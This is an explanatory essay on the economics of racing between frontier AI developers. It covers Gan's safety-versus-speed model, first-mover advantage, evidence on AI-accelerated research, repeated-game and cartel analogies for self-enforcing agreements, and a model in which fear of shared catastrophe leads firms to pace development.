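A developer that learns to build safer models can use some of the improvement to go faster. In Gan's model, if safety research became a quarter more productive and developers kept the same speed, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 63%. But the racing developers respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Their response cancels about a quarter of the safety gain, and up to a third if safety research improves by more.

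Forcing developers to do more safety research has a similar effect. If racing developers each had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would put the other 75% into capability research, and the chance of disaster would be 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, it would be 4%.

The 75% figure is hard to believe because it leaves no computing power for customers. Gan omits the income that developers earn from customers before the finish, so his developers lose nothing by abandoning their customers. Real developers need that income, which would limit how far they could speed up in response to a safety requirement.

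The idea that competitors offset safety gains by taking more risk predates this model. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, which presents work from 2022, compares it to the way seat belts can encourage riskier driving. Drivers usually offset only part of the benefit, but in the SPT model, companies competing for an advantage can offset all of it. Small safety improvements help most when companies give so little attention to safety that they are already moving as fast as they can.

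Gan applies his result to the White House Accord, which commits its signatories to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. He concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, since developers still gain as much from speed. This conclusion follows almost automatically because his model assumes that everyone already knows the hazard. An audit could still slow a developer down by convincing it that its models were more dangerous than it had thought.

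### Publishing every finding

Besides a common rule, Gan finds one other policy that would slow developers to the speed they would choose together. If each developer published its capability findings as soon as it made them, all three would work from the same knowledge and finish at the same time, so none could win the prize by being faster. Each developer's research would also move the common finishing date and the common hazard in the same proportion, so each developer would weigh the danger against the delay as the group does. The saving required for another month would fall from 8.3% to 0.25%.

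Economists usually worry that companies will do too little research if competitors can copy it at once. Here, a weaker incentive to do research is useful because it slows the race. But publishing research has this effect only if publication is complete and immediate. A developer that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to race again. Developers would therefore have to check each other for secret research, much as they would have to check compliance with a limit on the speed of development. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, who are not part of the model.

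The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes a narrower version in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would have to reserve a minimum share of their computing power for safety research and publish what they did with it, with limited exceptions. A company that relabelled capability work as safety research would then be paying for work whose results it had to share with competitors. This removes much of the reason to cheat, without requiring an auditor to decide what counts as safety research. However, companies may keep their best methods out of the safety work to avoid revealing them.

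### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% chance of disaster and the three companies from the same proposals. The AI Futures Project gave these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe. The 69 months and the 6% follow from that example and are not forecasts.

There may be no takeoff. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Gan's model covers only the third possibility.

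Two of the other inputs agree fairly well with what developers have done so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, or doubled every six months. It also reports that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's costs that year at $4.1 billion for research computing and $2.7 billion for serving customers, based on press reports. These figures make a research share of about half look reasonable at the start, but they offer much less support for assuming that computing power keeps doubling for 69 months, particularly if a common rule had made investors less eager to pay for it.

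Gan also tried a lower chance of disaster, 25%. A racing developer then requires a saving of 1.7% a month instead of 8.3%, and a common rule lowers the chance of disaster to about 4%. Developers still run more risk than the group would choose, but the contest's average share of the gap drops from 65% to 44%, so the hazard externality replaces the prize as the larger cause.

The weakest number is the sensitivity of the prize to arriving early, which Gan could not measure directly. He assumed that racing developers put 50% of their computing power into research, calculated that another month's delay would then save 8.3%, and set the contest just high enough to stop them from delaying. The 7.5% is what remains after he subtracts the wait and the hazard externality, so it would also include any effect of investor pressure or a chief executive's optimism. Halving the sensitivity would reduce the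 research share to 8% and the chance of disaster to 49%, while doubling it would raise the research share to the 95% limit. Evidence about the real reward for being first would therefore improve the model more than almost anything else.

Developers who underestimate the danger could race even with no prize for being first. Gan calculates that if the chance of disaster at full speed were about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality would be enough to make them race at 50%. Developers who believed the chance was 12% would therefore race at that speed without a prize, even if the true figure were 75%. Amodei's and Musk's estimates of 10% or more are not specifically about a full-speed takeoff, so they are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that some of what looks like a contest could be a difference of opinion about the danger.

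Gan's model also keeps the research share fixed throughout the race, so developers cannot go quickly at first and slow down near the end. Yet in his baseline, three-quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the rise in capability, which takes only the last three months of an 18-month race. The AI Futures Project thinks delay is most valuable late, because the danger is greatest then and the more capable models can help with safety research. Gan instead assumes that developers learn the same amount from a month of safety research at every stage. If the AI Futures Project is right, a rule that took effect late could provide more safety with less delay than Gan's common rule does.

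A developer with a fixed share also cannot respond to what its rivals do, either by matching a slowdown or by speeding up to punish a rival that breaks an agreement. This may make the common rule look harder to sustain than it is, because a developer tempted by the 224 for racing alone does not have to consider how the other two will react when they notice.

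## What a developer gains by being first

Gan's results depend heavily on how much a developer gains by arriving early. The gain could be commercial, if the leader wins customers and keeps them. It could be technical, if AI speeds up AI research so much that a small lead grows. It could also be strategic, if the leader gains power over its rivals or over the rules they all follow. Commercial leads in 2026 were valuable but short-lived. A gain large enough to justify great risks would probably have to be technical or strategic, and the evidence for gains of either kind is still weak.

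### Pioneers and latecomers

Economists have studied first-mover advantage, the lasting gain from entering a market before one's rivals, mostly in ordinary product markets. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, identified three sources of it. A pioneer can stay ahead in technology, acquire scarce assets before its rivals, and benefit from *switching costs*, the money and trouble of changing to a later brand.

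Latecomers have advantages too. They can build on what the pioneer paid to develop, and they can wait to see which technology works and what customers want. A new technology can make the pioneer's lead worthless, and the pioneer may be too committed to its existing approach to respond. OpenAI's rivals all learned from ChatGPT, at no cost to themselves, that millions of people would use a chatbot.

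Studies that found lasting benefits for pioneers often surveyed companies that still existed. This left out the pioneers that had failed, according to *First to Market, First to Fail?*, a critique in MIT Sloan Management Review. The surveys also asked a current employee whether the company had been the pioneer, and someone at a successful latecomer might well have said yes. UCLA Anderson Review's *How first mover advantage once unquestioned lost its grip on entrepreneurs* describes how Lieberman himself became perhaps the most outspoken sceptic in the field. Later research, reviewed in *Entry Timing Advantages*, also considers a company's resources and market conditions. Whether being first helps an AI developer therefore depends on how easily rivals can catch up and customers can leave.

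### Short leads and large revenues

Rivals have caught up quickly so far. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, and the median model had stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder. That figure is per model, so a developer that replaced its own leading model could have led for longer.

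Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only about four months behind the best closed models. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared the best of each on the same index and found an average gap of 8 points since January, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The previous October, they had estimated a lag of three months, so open models had not been closing the gap.

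Even a short lead can be worth a lot of money. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in its latest quarter. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* also reports the company's warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to less constrained competitors.

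If nobody had released anything better, Anthropic's customers would presumably have kept using an older Claude model, so the 80% does not mean that Anthropic would lose most of its revenue if it released nothing for six months. A delay therefore costs a company much more if it delays alone than if its rivals delay too.

OpenAI's sales in late 2026 also depended on its newest model. They surged after the company launched GPT-6 in September but stalled after the less popular GPT-6.2. OpenAI's *run rate*, which projects recent sales over a full year, was just over $40 billion in August, about twice the level at the end of 2025, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). At the end of November it was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to a Wall Street Journal report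 in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

Anthropic's revenue run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). It reached about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Anthropic and OpenAI have calculated revenue differently, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, so each company's growth is more informative than the gap between their figures.

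OpenAI kept much of the market it pioneered. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in November, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI in total sales during the year, partly because of its coding tool. A pioneer can thus keep its first customers and still lose its overall lead to a rival that finds a better-paying market.

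It is unclear how hard it would be for users to leave Claude Code. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to 12 months but argues that switching costs last. Companies have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software, so replacing it would take more than changing models. But Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that the risk of businesses in general switching to cheaper models was existential and growing.

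On Vercel, a platform that lets software developers route requests to different models, open models handled 13% of the text in April and more than half in August, TechCentral.ie reports, so switching is easy for many users. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers seem willing to pay extra for the best model on difficult work, but the price of any fixed level of performance has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024.

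Scarce assets could make a commercial lead last longer. A company with high revenue can reserve computing power years ahead, leaving less for its rivals. It may also attract sought-after researchers and learn from how its customers use its models. These advantages have not yet stopped the technical lead from passing from one developer to another, perhaps because several developers can afford to reserve huge numbers of chips.

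### Could a lead start to grow?

A technical lead might last longer if AI took over more of the work of building AI. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other, and each doubles its research speed when it reaches a certain level of capability. The leader works at double speed for three months before the follower reaches that level. The follower is still three months behind, but three months of work now produces as much progress as six months did before.

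Accelerating AI progress widens the leader's advantage in capability. By itself, it doesn't change how long the follower takes to reach the leader's current level. That delay grows only if the leader also gains something the follower lacks, such as money for more chips or a method that others cannot copy. If the follower can copy the leader's methods, the delay shrinks.

Anthropic reports large gains from automation. In June its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. By autumn, employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR estimated in a November study that the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as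 before October 2025. The productivity figure may be too high because it came partly from informal polls, and research may need other things more than faster coding.

Even the estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

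On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of capability gains. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

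These findings do not show that the acceleration could continue by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one in which AI can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power. Whether this happens depends on *elasticities*, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to another.

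AI can help research a great deal without causing a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose, as a simplification, that each doubling of capability takes 60% more research than the one before. If each doubling also lets the developer do 40% more research a month, the next one takes 14% longer (1.6/1.4), and progress slows unless the developer adds chips or people. If each doubling lets it do 80% more research a month, the next one takes 11% less time (1.6/1.8), and the acceleration sustains itself.

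METR's estimate cannot distinguish between these cases, because Anthropic's outside inputs kept growing. METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up, but it did not observe what would have happened if that growth had stopped. The feedback from AI to AI research is real, but nobody has shown that it is strong enough to continue without more chips and people.

A growing lead might also be hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the acceleration becomes clear only when one counts Anthropic's unreleased models. One developer could pull away in private while the public lead kept changing every few weeks. Anthropic redacted details from METR's study, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish fears those details would give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating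 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, rivals could copy at least some of what drives the speed-up, and the lead depends on keeping it secret.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce this reward. If the law covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's 14-day rule does, a leader three months ahead could not use its new model for capability research until its rival had nearly caught up. The rival could then use its equivalent model at once, because that model would not advance the frontier. The leader would keep its head start with customers but lose most of its head start in research.

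### Power over rivals and rules

The most a developer could gain by being first is a lead so large that it could dictate terms to the others. No developer has come close to such a lead, so arguments that one is possible rest on reasoning about future systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even a state could count on dominating others by reaching AGI first. A company has even less reason to count on this, because its government can regulate it, seize its computers or arrest its managers.

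Influence over the rules is a smaller but more realistic prize. The main proposals for common standards in 2026 came from Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, who all run leading laboratories, and Gomez complained about this. Their companies also have different interests in the details. A compulsory wait after each frontier model mostly slows whoever is ahead, while the fixed costs of audits and licences weigh more heavily on small developers. But a company only needs to be among the leaders to have a say, so this prize gives it a reason to keep up but little reason to get another month ahead.

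### Racing for an uncertain prize

A developer can have good reason to race for a large prize even if it thinks the prize probably does not exist. Suppose that speeding up costs it 10 and raises its chance of being first by 20 percentage points. If being first brings only an ordinary commercial lead worth 20, the extra speed has an expected value of 4, less than it costs. But if the developer sees a one in ten chance that the lead will keep growing and be worth 500, the expected prize rises to 68 and the extra speed is worth 13.6, more than it costs. Any chance above about 6% would be enough to justify speeding up.

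Experience does little to correct the belief that a developer can gain a decisive lead. Each time one developer overtakes another, a believer can say that the decisive lead will come later, when AI does more of the research. A sceptical rival may have to speed up too, because its customers will leave if the believer's models are much better.

Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the belief influences business plans. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads it as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop", meaning that its AI builds and trains the next AI. Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A prospectus has to sell shares as well as disclose risks, so it may overstate how much the company depends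 on this plan, but rivals who read it will still expect Anthropic to pursue the plan.

### When a lead gives room to slow down

The same prize can make a developer more careful once its lead is secure. Suppose one developer is nine months from a powerful system and its only rival is 15 months away. The first to finish gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If the leader hurries, it has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves it with nothing, so its expected payoff is 70. If it spends four more months on safety, it still finishes first, and the risk falls to 20%. That raises its expected payoff to 80, so it has reason to take the extra time.

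Now suppose the leader thinks there is a one in four chance that its rival has an unreleased model that puts it only ten months away. Waiting is then worth only 60 (three-quarters of 80), so the leader hurries. It will wait only if it thinks the chance is below one in eight. Reliable evidence that rivals have no such model could therefore slow a leader down even without an agreement.

The leads of 2026 were mostly too short for this. An American frontier developer that waited four months would probably have lost its place. American developers have a longer lead as a group, because Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. If they all slowed down together, they could use some of that time for safety, but the lead is far shorter than the 51 months that Gan's common rule would add to the takeoff.

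## Repeated dealings, retaliation and reputation

In the two-firm examples, each firm chose only once. Frontier developers train new models repeatedly, so one that breaks an agreement now will soon face the same rivals, who may by then know what it did. The threat of retaliation can make restraint the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. This works only if the developers expect enough later rounds for the threat to matter, and if they can punish a defector without doing too much harm to themselves.

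### The price of cheating once

Suppose the two firms play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 64, 50, 35 and 16 once for each generation of models. Both follow a *grim trigger*, meaning each holds back until the other races and then races in every later generation.

A firm that cheats gets 64 instead of 50, a gain of 14. In each later generation it gets 35 instead of 50, a loss of 15. How much these losses count depends on the firm's *discount factor*, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next generation's payoff relative to this one's. If the discount factor is δ, the losses are worth 15δ + 15δ² + 15δ³ and so on, which adds up to 15δ/(1 − δ). The firm does at least as well by holding back if this total is 14 or more, and that requires

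δ ≥ (64 − 50)/(64 − 35) = 14/29, or about 0.48.

Most companies would pass this test easily. If cheating led the two firms to race for ever, a cheat that values the next generation's payoff at 95% of this one's would lose 285, about 20 times what it gained. One generation of racing followed by a return to restraint would also be just enough to deter cheating, because the cheat would lose 14.25.

Repetition makes restraint possible but not certain. If each firm expects the other to race in every generation, both will race, which is also an equilibrium. The calculation also assumes that each firm immediately sees what the other has done. If the detection lag (the time between a defection and its discovery) is long, a cheat can collect its gain for longer.

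### If this generation could be the last

The agreement unravels if both firms know which generation will be the last. Neither can punish the other for a breach in that generation, so both will race in it whatever happened before. They therefore have no reason to hold back in the second-to-last generation either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier one.

Developers don't know when the last generation will come, but some of them think that one company's lead could become permanent. Suppose each generation has a 50% chance of being the last that matters. A firm with a discount factor of 0.95 then behaves as if the factor were 0.475, because the next payoff has only a 50% chance of counting. Its later losses from cheating total 13.6 after discounting, slightly less than the 14 it gains, so it cheats.

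| Chance that this generation is the last that matters | Effective discount factor | Later losses from cheating (the gain is 14) | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 285 | 7% |
| 10% | 0.86 | 88 | 20% |
| 25% | 0.71 | 37 | 45% |
| 40% | 0.57 | 20 | 76% |
| 50% | 0.475 | 13.6 | Restraint never pays |

The last column allows for the possibility that the rival will race no matter what. A firm that holds back against such a rival gets 16 instead of 35 in the first generation, a loss of 19, before it learns its mistake and races too. At a 40% chance of a last generation, holding back gains the firm about 6 if the rival follows the grim trigger, so the firm has to be at least 76% sure that the rival will do so for holding back to be worthwhile.

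The gain from cheating matters as well as the number of rounds. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) studied companies that keep prices high without a formal agreement. When demand is strong, a company that undercuts the others immediately wins more sales than usual, while its punishment comes later, when demand is normal. The temptation to cheat is therefore often greatest in a boom.

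The same would happen to the two AI firms if the prize were 300 in one generation and 100 in all later ones. A firm would gain 42 instead of 14 by cheating in that generation. If each generation had a 25% chance of being the last, the later losses of 37 would no longer deter cheating.

In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, the companies lower their prices during a boom to reduce the gain from undercutting. Developers could similarly agree to a looser limit for the generation of models where the temptation to cheat is greatest, but caution might well matter most for that generation.

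*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) points out that the result reverses if booms tend to last, because companies then have more future profit to lose if their agreement collapses. If each generation of AI models were worth 50% more than the one before, a firm that saw a 50% chance of each generation being the last would behave as if its discount factor were 0.71, and the agreement could survive. An AI breakthrough could therefore strengthen an agreement if developers expected larger prizes to follow, or destroy it if they expected the winner to end the contest.

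### What people do in repeated dilemmas

Experimenters have tested these ideas by paying people to play a prisoner's dilemma in which a random draw after each round decides whether the game continues. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. Most participants played many of these games, usually with a new partner for each game.

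People cooperated more when they expected the game to last longer, but mainly after they had gained experience. With one typical set of payoffs, raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% increased the estimated rate of cooperation in the opening round from 49% to 62% in people's first game, and from 20% to 81% in their 15th. Frontier developers still have little experience of cooperating with one another, and if they fail badly they may not get another chance.

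By their seventh game, 49% of participants cooperated in the opening round if the game met the grim-trigger test, compared with 14% if it did not. About half therefore defected even when cooperation could have left them better off.

Doubt about what the partner will do explains much of this. Dal Bó and Fréchette also applied a stricter test, *risk dominance*. A game passes if cooperating is the better choice for someone who thinks the partner is equally likely to follow a grim trigger or to defect every time. In games that passed the first test but failed this one, people cooperated about as rarely as in a dilemma they played only once.

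For the two AI firms, the stricter test requires a discount factor of at least 0.69. A firm that starts with a factor of 0.95 falls below that threshold once the chance of a last generation exceeds 28%, whereas the grim-trigger condition fails only above 49%. If companies behave like the participants, agreements will start to fail well before the chance reaches the level at which they must fail in theory.

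The motives found in the experiments seem relevant, although students who play for small sums may be a poor guide to how a company's board behaves. People who gave more money to strangers in a separate test cooperated more in games where cooperation could not pay, but not in repeated games where it could. This suggests that the goodwill of the people who run the laboratories matters most when the payoffs do not support an agreement.

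### Price wars that nobody started

Cartels are the closest commercial precedent for a self-enforcing limit among rivals. Their members agree to sell less to keep prices high, but each could profit by secretly selling more. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analysed how a cartel can police itself when demand is uncertain. Its members see the market price but not each other's output, so when the price falls they cannot tell whether someone has cheated or customers are buying less.

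Cartel members have to respond to a fall in price with at least a temporary price war, even when the cause may be bad luck. If they excused every fall, a cheat could always blame bad luck too. Price wars therefore break out even when every member has kept the agreement, and they help hold the cartel together.

AI developers would face the same difficulty. A rival's new model may be surprisingly good because the rival broke a limit on computing power or because its researchers had a good idea. Suppose the public evidence reveals a real breach 70% of the time and gives a false alarm in 10% of the generations in which both firms comply. A grim trigger then works only if the discount factor is at least 0.65, up from 0.48. Even if neither firm cheats, it also leads to permanent racing after ten generations on average.

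A shorter punishment reduces the time lost to racing. With a discount factor of 0.95, two generations of racing after each alarm are just enough to deter cheating. But two honest firms would still spend one generation in six racing, and in this example each of those generations has a 30% chance of disaster. A mistaken punishment is therefore more dangerous here than in a cartel, which can hope to earn back the profit it loses in a mistaken price war.

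People seem to become more tolerant when they know the evidence is unreliable. In one set of experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, the computer usually reversed one in eight of the participants' choices. Many participants retaliated only after two or three bad results, or resumed cooperating after a period of punishment. Developers could write similar patience into an agreement, but each extra warning would give a real cheat more time.

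### Why cartels last or fall apart

Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels last about five years on average, but many collapse within a year and some last for decades. The De Beers diamond cartel went a century before its first breakdown. Historians and prosecutors know only about the cartels that left records or got caught, so the true average could be quite different.

Cheating ended fewer cartels than the theory might suggest. New competitors and disputes over how to adapt agreements to changing conditions were more common problems. American sugar refiners met every week to revise their rules, partly because members kept finding new ways to cheat. An AI agreement would also need regular revision, since a developer that could no longer relabel its product work as safety research might find another loophole.

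Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average. Authorities broke up almost 80% of them, and only six ended mainly because of cheating. Many others survived occasional cheating by their members.

New competitors brought down the vitamin B6 cartel. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel's members soon gave up. An agreement among American AI developers would be similarly exposed to competition from Chinese developers, and could fail even if its members trusted each other.

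About 80% of the cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices, and some hired an outsider to handle them. A Swiss company called Fides collected reports from European makers of cartonboard and sent back only the combined totals. AI developers could similarly give confidential access to evaluators, who could tell rivals whether a company had kept to the limit but keep its methods secret. This would ease the problem that Anthropic's redactions exposed, as long as the rivals trusted the evaluators.

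A third of the cartels had a plan for compensating members that sold less than their share. In the vitamin A cartel, a company that had sold too much had to buy vitamins from the others at the end of the year. Cartels with such plans were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Cartels already in trouble may have had more to retaliate against, but the pattern gives little support to the idea that punishment strengthens agreements. For AI developers, the equivalent of compensation might be an extra month's wait for a company that had exceeded the limit.

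The study also found that members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep a cartel going. A developer that might run out of money before the next generation has little reason to care how its rivals will behave then.

### Who remembers a broken promise

Customers, recruits and governments, as well as rivals, can punish a company for breaking its word, and their reactions add to the later losses in the table. At a 50% chance of a last generation, the agreement fails by less than half a point, so a small extra penalty would save it.

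In his survey *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) emphasises that cooperation in large groups depends on who deals with whom, what they know about each other, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. For the same reasons, a company's reputation works differently with each of its audiences.

Rivals use a company's record to judge what it will do next. In an earlier example, two firms each had to be 87% sure that the other would not race, but each saw a 20% chance that its rival was a bold firm that would race regardless. Suppose they first exchange a smaller promise, such as admitting evaluators. A bold firm would break it half the time, and a careful one only 5% of the time, by accident. If the rival keeps the promise, the chance that it is bold falls from 20% to 12%, so the firm can be up to 88% sure of it, which is just enough. If the rival breaks the promise, the chance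 rises to 71%, and the rival would then have to keep five such promises in a row before the firm could be 87% sure of it.

Small promises can build the trust that a larger agreement needs, but only if keeping them requires a sacrifice that a bold firm might refuse to make. A clever bold firm could also keep every small promise so that its rivals trust it when a large gain comes within reach.

**Customers** are unlikely to punish a company for breaking a limit on how fast it develops AI, because the breach brings them a better model sooner. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, so many buyers might reward the breach. Customers have more reason to leave over a broken promise about privacy or reliability. A bank that learned a developer had ignored its safety commitments might also wonder whether it would keep its other promises.

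**Recruits** understand the dangers better and are harder to replace. Amodei's account of Anthropic's recruits suggests that some developers adjust their practices to attract staff. Employees can also expose a breach. According to Levenstein and Suslow, whistleblowers set off the investigations into the lysine and citric acid cartels, though those informants revealed secret agreements rather than secret breaches of an agreement. But researchers who leave in protest mostly hurt the company's next model, so their departure is a weak threat to a company that thinks the current model will decide everything.

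**Governments** can do the most damage to a company that breaks a voluntary promise, since they can cancel its contracts, investigate it or replace the promise with a law. A new law would bind every developer, however, so the company that provoked it would bear only part of the burden. A penalty aimed at that company alone would be a stronger deterrent and would do less harm to other developers.

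Governments can also help companies learn to cooperate. The US steel industry limited competition with government approval from 1933 until 1935, when the Supreme Court struck down the law that allowed it. One study described by Levenstein and Suslow found that the steel companies kept cooperating afterwards. A temporary legal limit on AI development might likewise lead developers to keep cooperating after it ends, though steelmakers did not expect any one year's production to decide who would dominate the industry permanently.

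That expectation weakens a company's reputation with all four audiences. If the final prize were 1,000 instead of 100, a company would immediately gain 140 by cheating. Rivals would have no later round in which to respond, and the winner might no longer need the customers, recruits or official goodwill it had lost. A company's record of keeping promises when little was at stake is therefore weak evidence of what it would do near the end.

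### When punishment endangers everyone

A firm may hesitate to punish a rival's breach by joining the race if racing could also destroy the firm itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the wronged firm gets a payoff of 35 if it joins the race and 16 if it keeps holding back, so its threat to retaliate is believable. In chicken, where it is nearly fatal for both to race, the wronged firm gets 5 if it joins and 16 if it stays out. The defector knows this and can ignore the threat.

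Even in the prisoner's dilemma, both firms might prefer to forgive a breach. Suppose a disaster would end their business for good. With a discount factor of 0.95, a return to mutual restraint is worth 1,000 to each firm. If they first race for one generation as a punishment, with a 30% chance of disaster, that value drops to 700. A defector could apologise and propose a fresh start, and the wronged firm would lose 300 by refusing. But a firm that expects to be forgiven has less reason to keep the agreement.

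People do not always reason this way. In another experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, participants kept trying to cooperate fully even when, in theory, full cooperation depended on punishments that both sides would rather cancel. A company might likewise carry out a threat out of anger or pride, or so that its next threat is believed. Penalties that add no danger, such as a longer wait for the offender or the loss of a government contract, would be easier to believe.

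The fear that weakens retaliation also makes cheating less attractive, because a firm that races alone risks its own future too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model in which the hazard depends on how far AI capabilities exceed safety. A greater hazard and more patience both favour pacing over racing in this model, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as developers can advance capabilities.

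## When fear of a shared disaster makes both firms hold back

A developer that fears a disaster may slow down even if no rival threatens to punish it for racing. Whether its rivals also slow down depends on what they could gain by passing it. The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia model this problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, fear alone can hold two firms to a safe pace, but only if the danger is large compared with the profit they give up. Over a wide range of levels of danger, the same two firms could just as well end up racing.

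### A race against a moving threshold

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety is measured on the same scale and grows at a steady rate g, which is below 1 and which the firms cannot influence. If g is 0.5, safety keeps up with a firm that develops at half speed.

The *safety threshold* is the level that safety has reached. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below it. Once the leader passes it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The follower's capability doesn't affect the danger. If the leader then pauses, the danger continues until safety catches up, because the leader's existing model is still above the threshold.

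A firm's profit rises at rate a with its own capability and falls at rate b with its rival's. Suppose a = 2 and b = 1. If both firms race, each gains 2 from its own progress and loses 1 from its rival's, so each firm's profit grows by 1 per unit of time. If both firms pace, which in this model means moving along the threshold at half speed, each firm's profit grows by only 0.5 per unit of time, but there is no risk of disaster.

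### Three levels of danger

Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(a − b), or 0.5, to the growth rate of each firm's profits. Both firms are better off pacing if the hazard above the threshold is more than 0.5.

Suppose a firm has just reached the threshold ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. If the firm drops to half speed, it avoids the danger until the rival catches up, but it gives up (1 − g)a, or 1.0, of its own profit growth. The rival's progress costs the firm the same either way, so the firm gains by slowing only if the hazard is above 1.0.

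| Hazard above the threshold | Stable plans |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

The firms' plans are stable if they form a Nash equilibrium from every position in the race, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing only its own plan. The hazard may grow as the leader moves further above the threshold. If it does, the cutoffs apply to the *effective hazard*, the constant rate that would give a race from the threshold the same value as the growing hazard does.

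Below 0.5, no threat of retaliation can sustain permanent pacing. The worst a rival can do to a firm that races is to race too, and even then the firm does better than if both had paced.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. At a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.4 to each of two level firms and racing is worth 0.3448, both relative to initial profit. Suppose a firm at the threshold has a small lead of 0.1 and slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too and gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing all along. If the rival joins it in pacing once they are level, the leader gets about 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will join it.

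That is much less trust than the 87% in one of the earlier two-firm examples, because a lead of 0.1 is not worth much. A leader has to let its rival catch up before they can pace together, so a larger lead makes restraint less attractive. At the same hazard, a firm with a lead of more than about 0.29 would rather keep racing, even if it were certain that its rival would pace after catching up. Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be hardest among close front-runners, but in this model a small gap makes cooperation easier because neither firm has much of a lead to give up.

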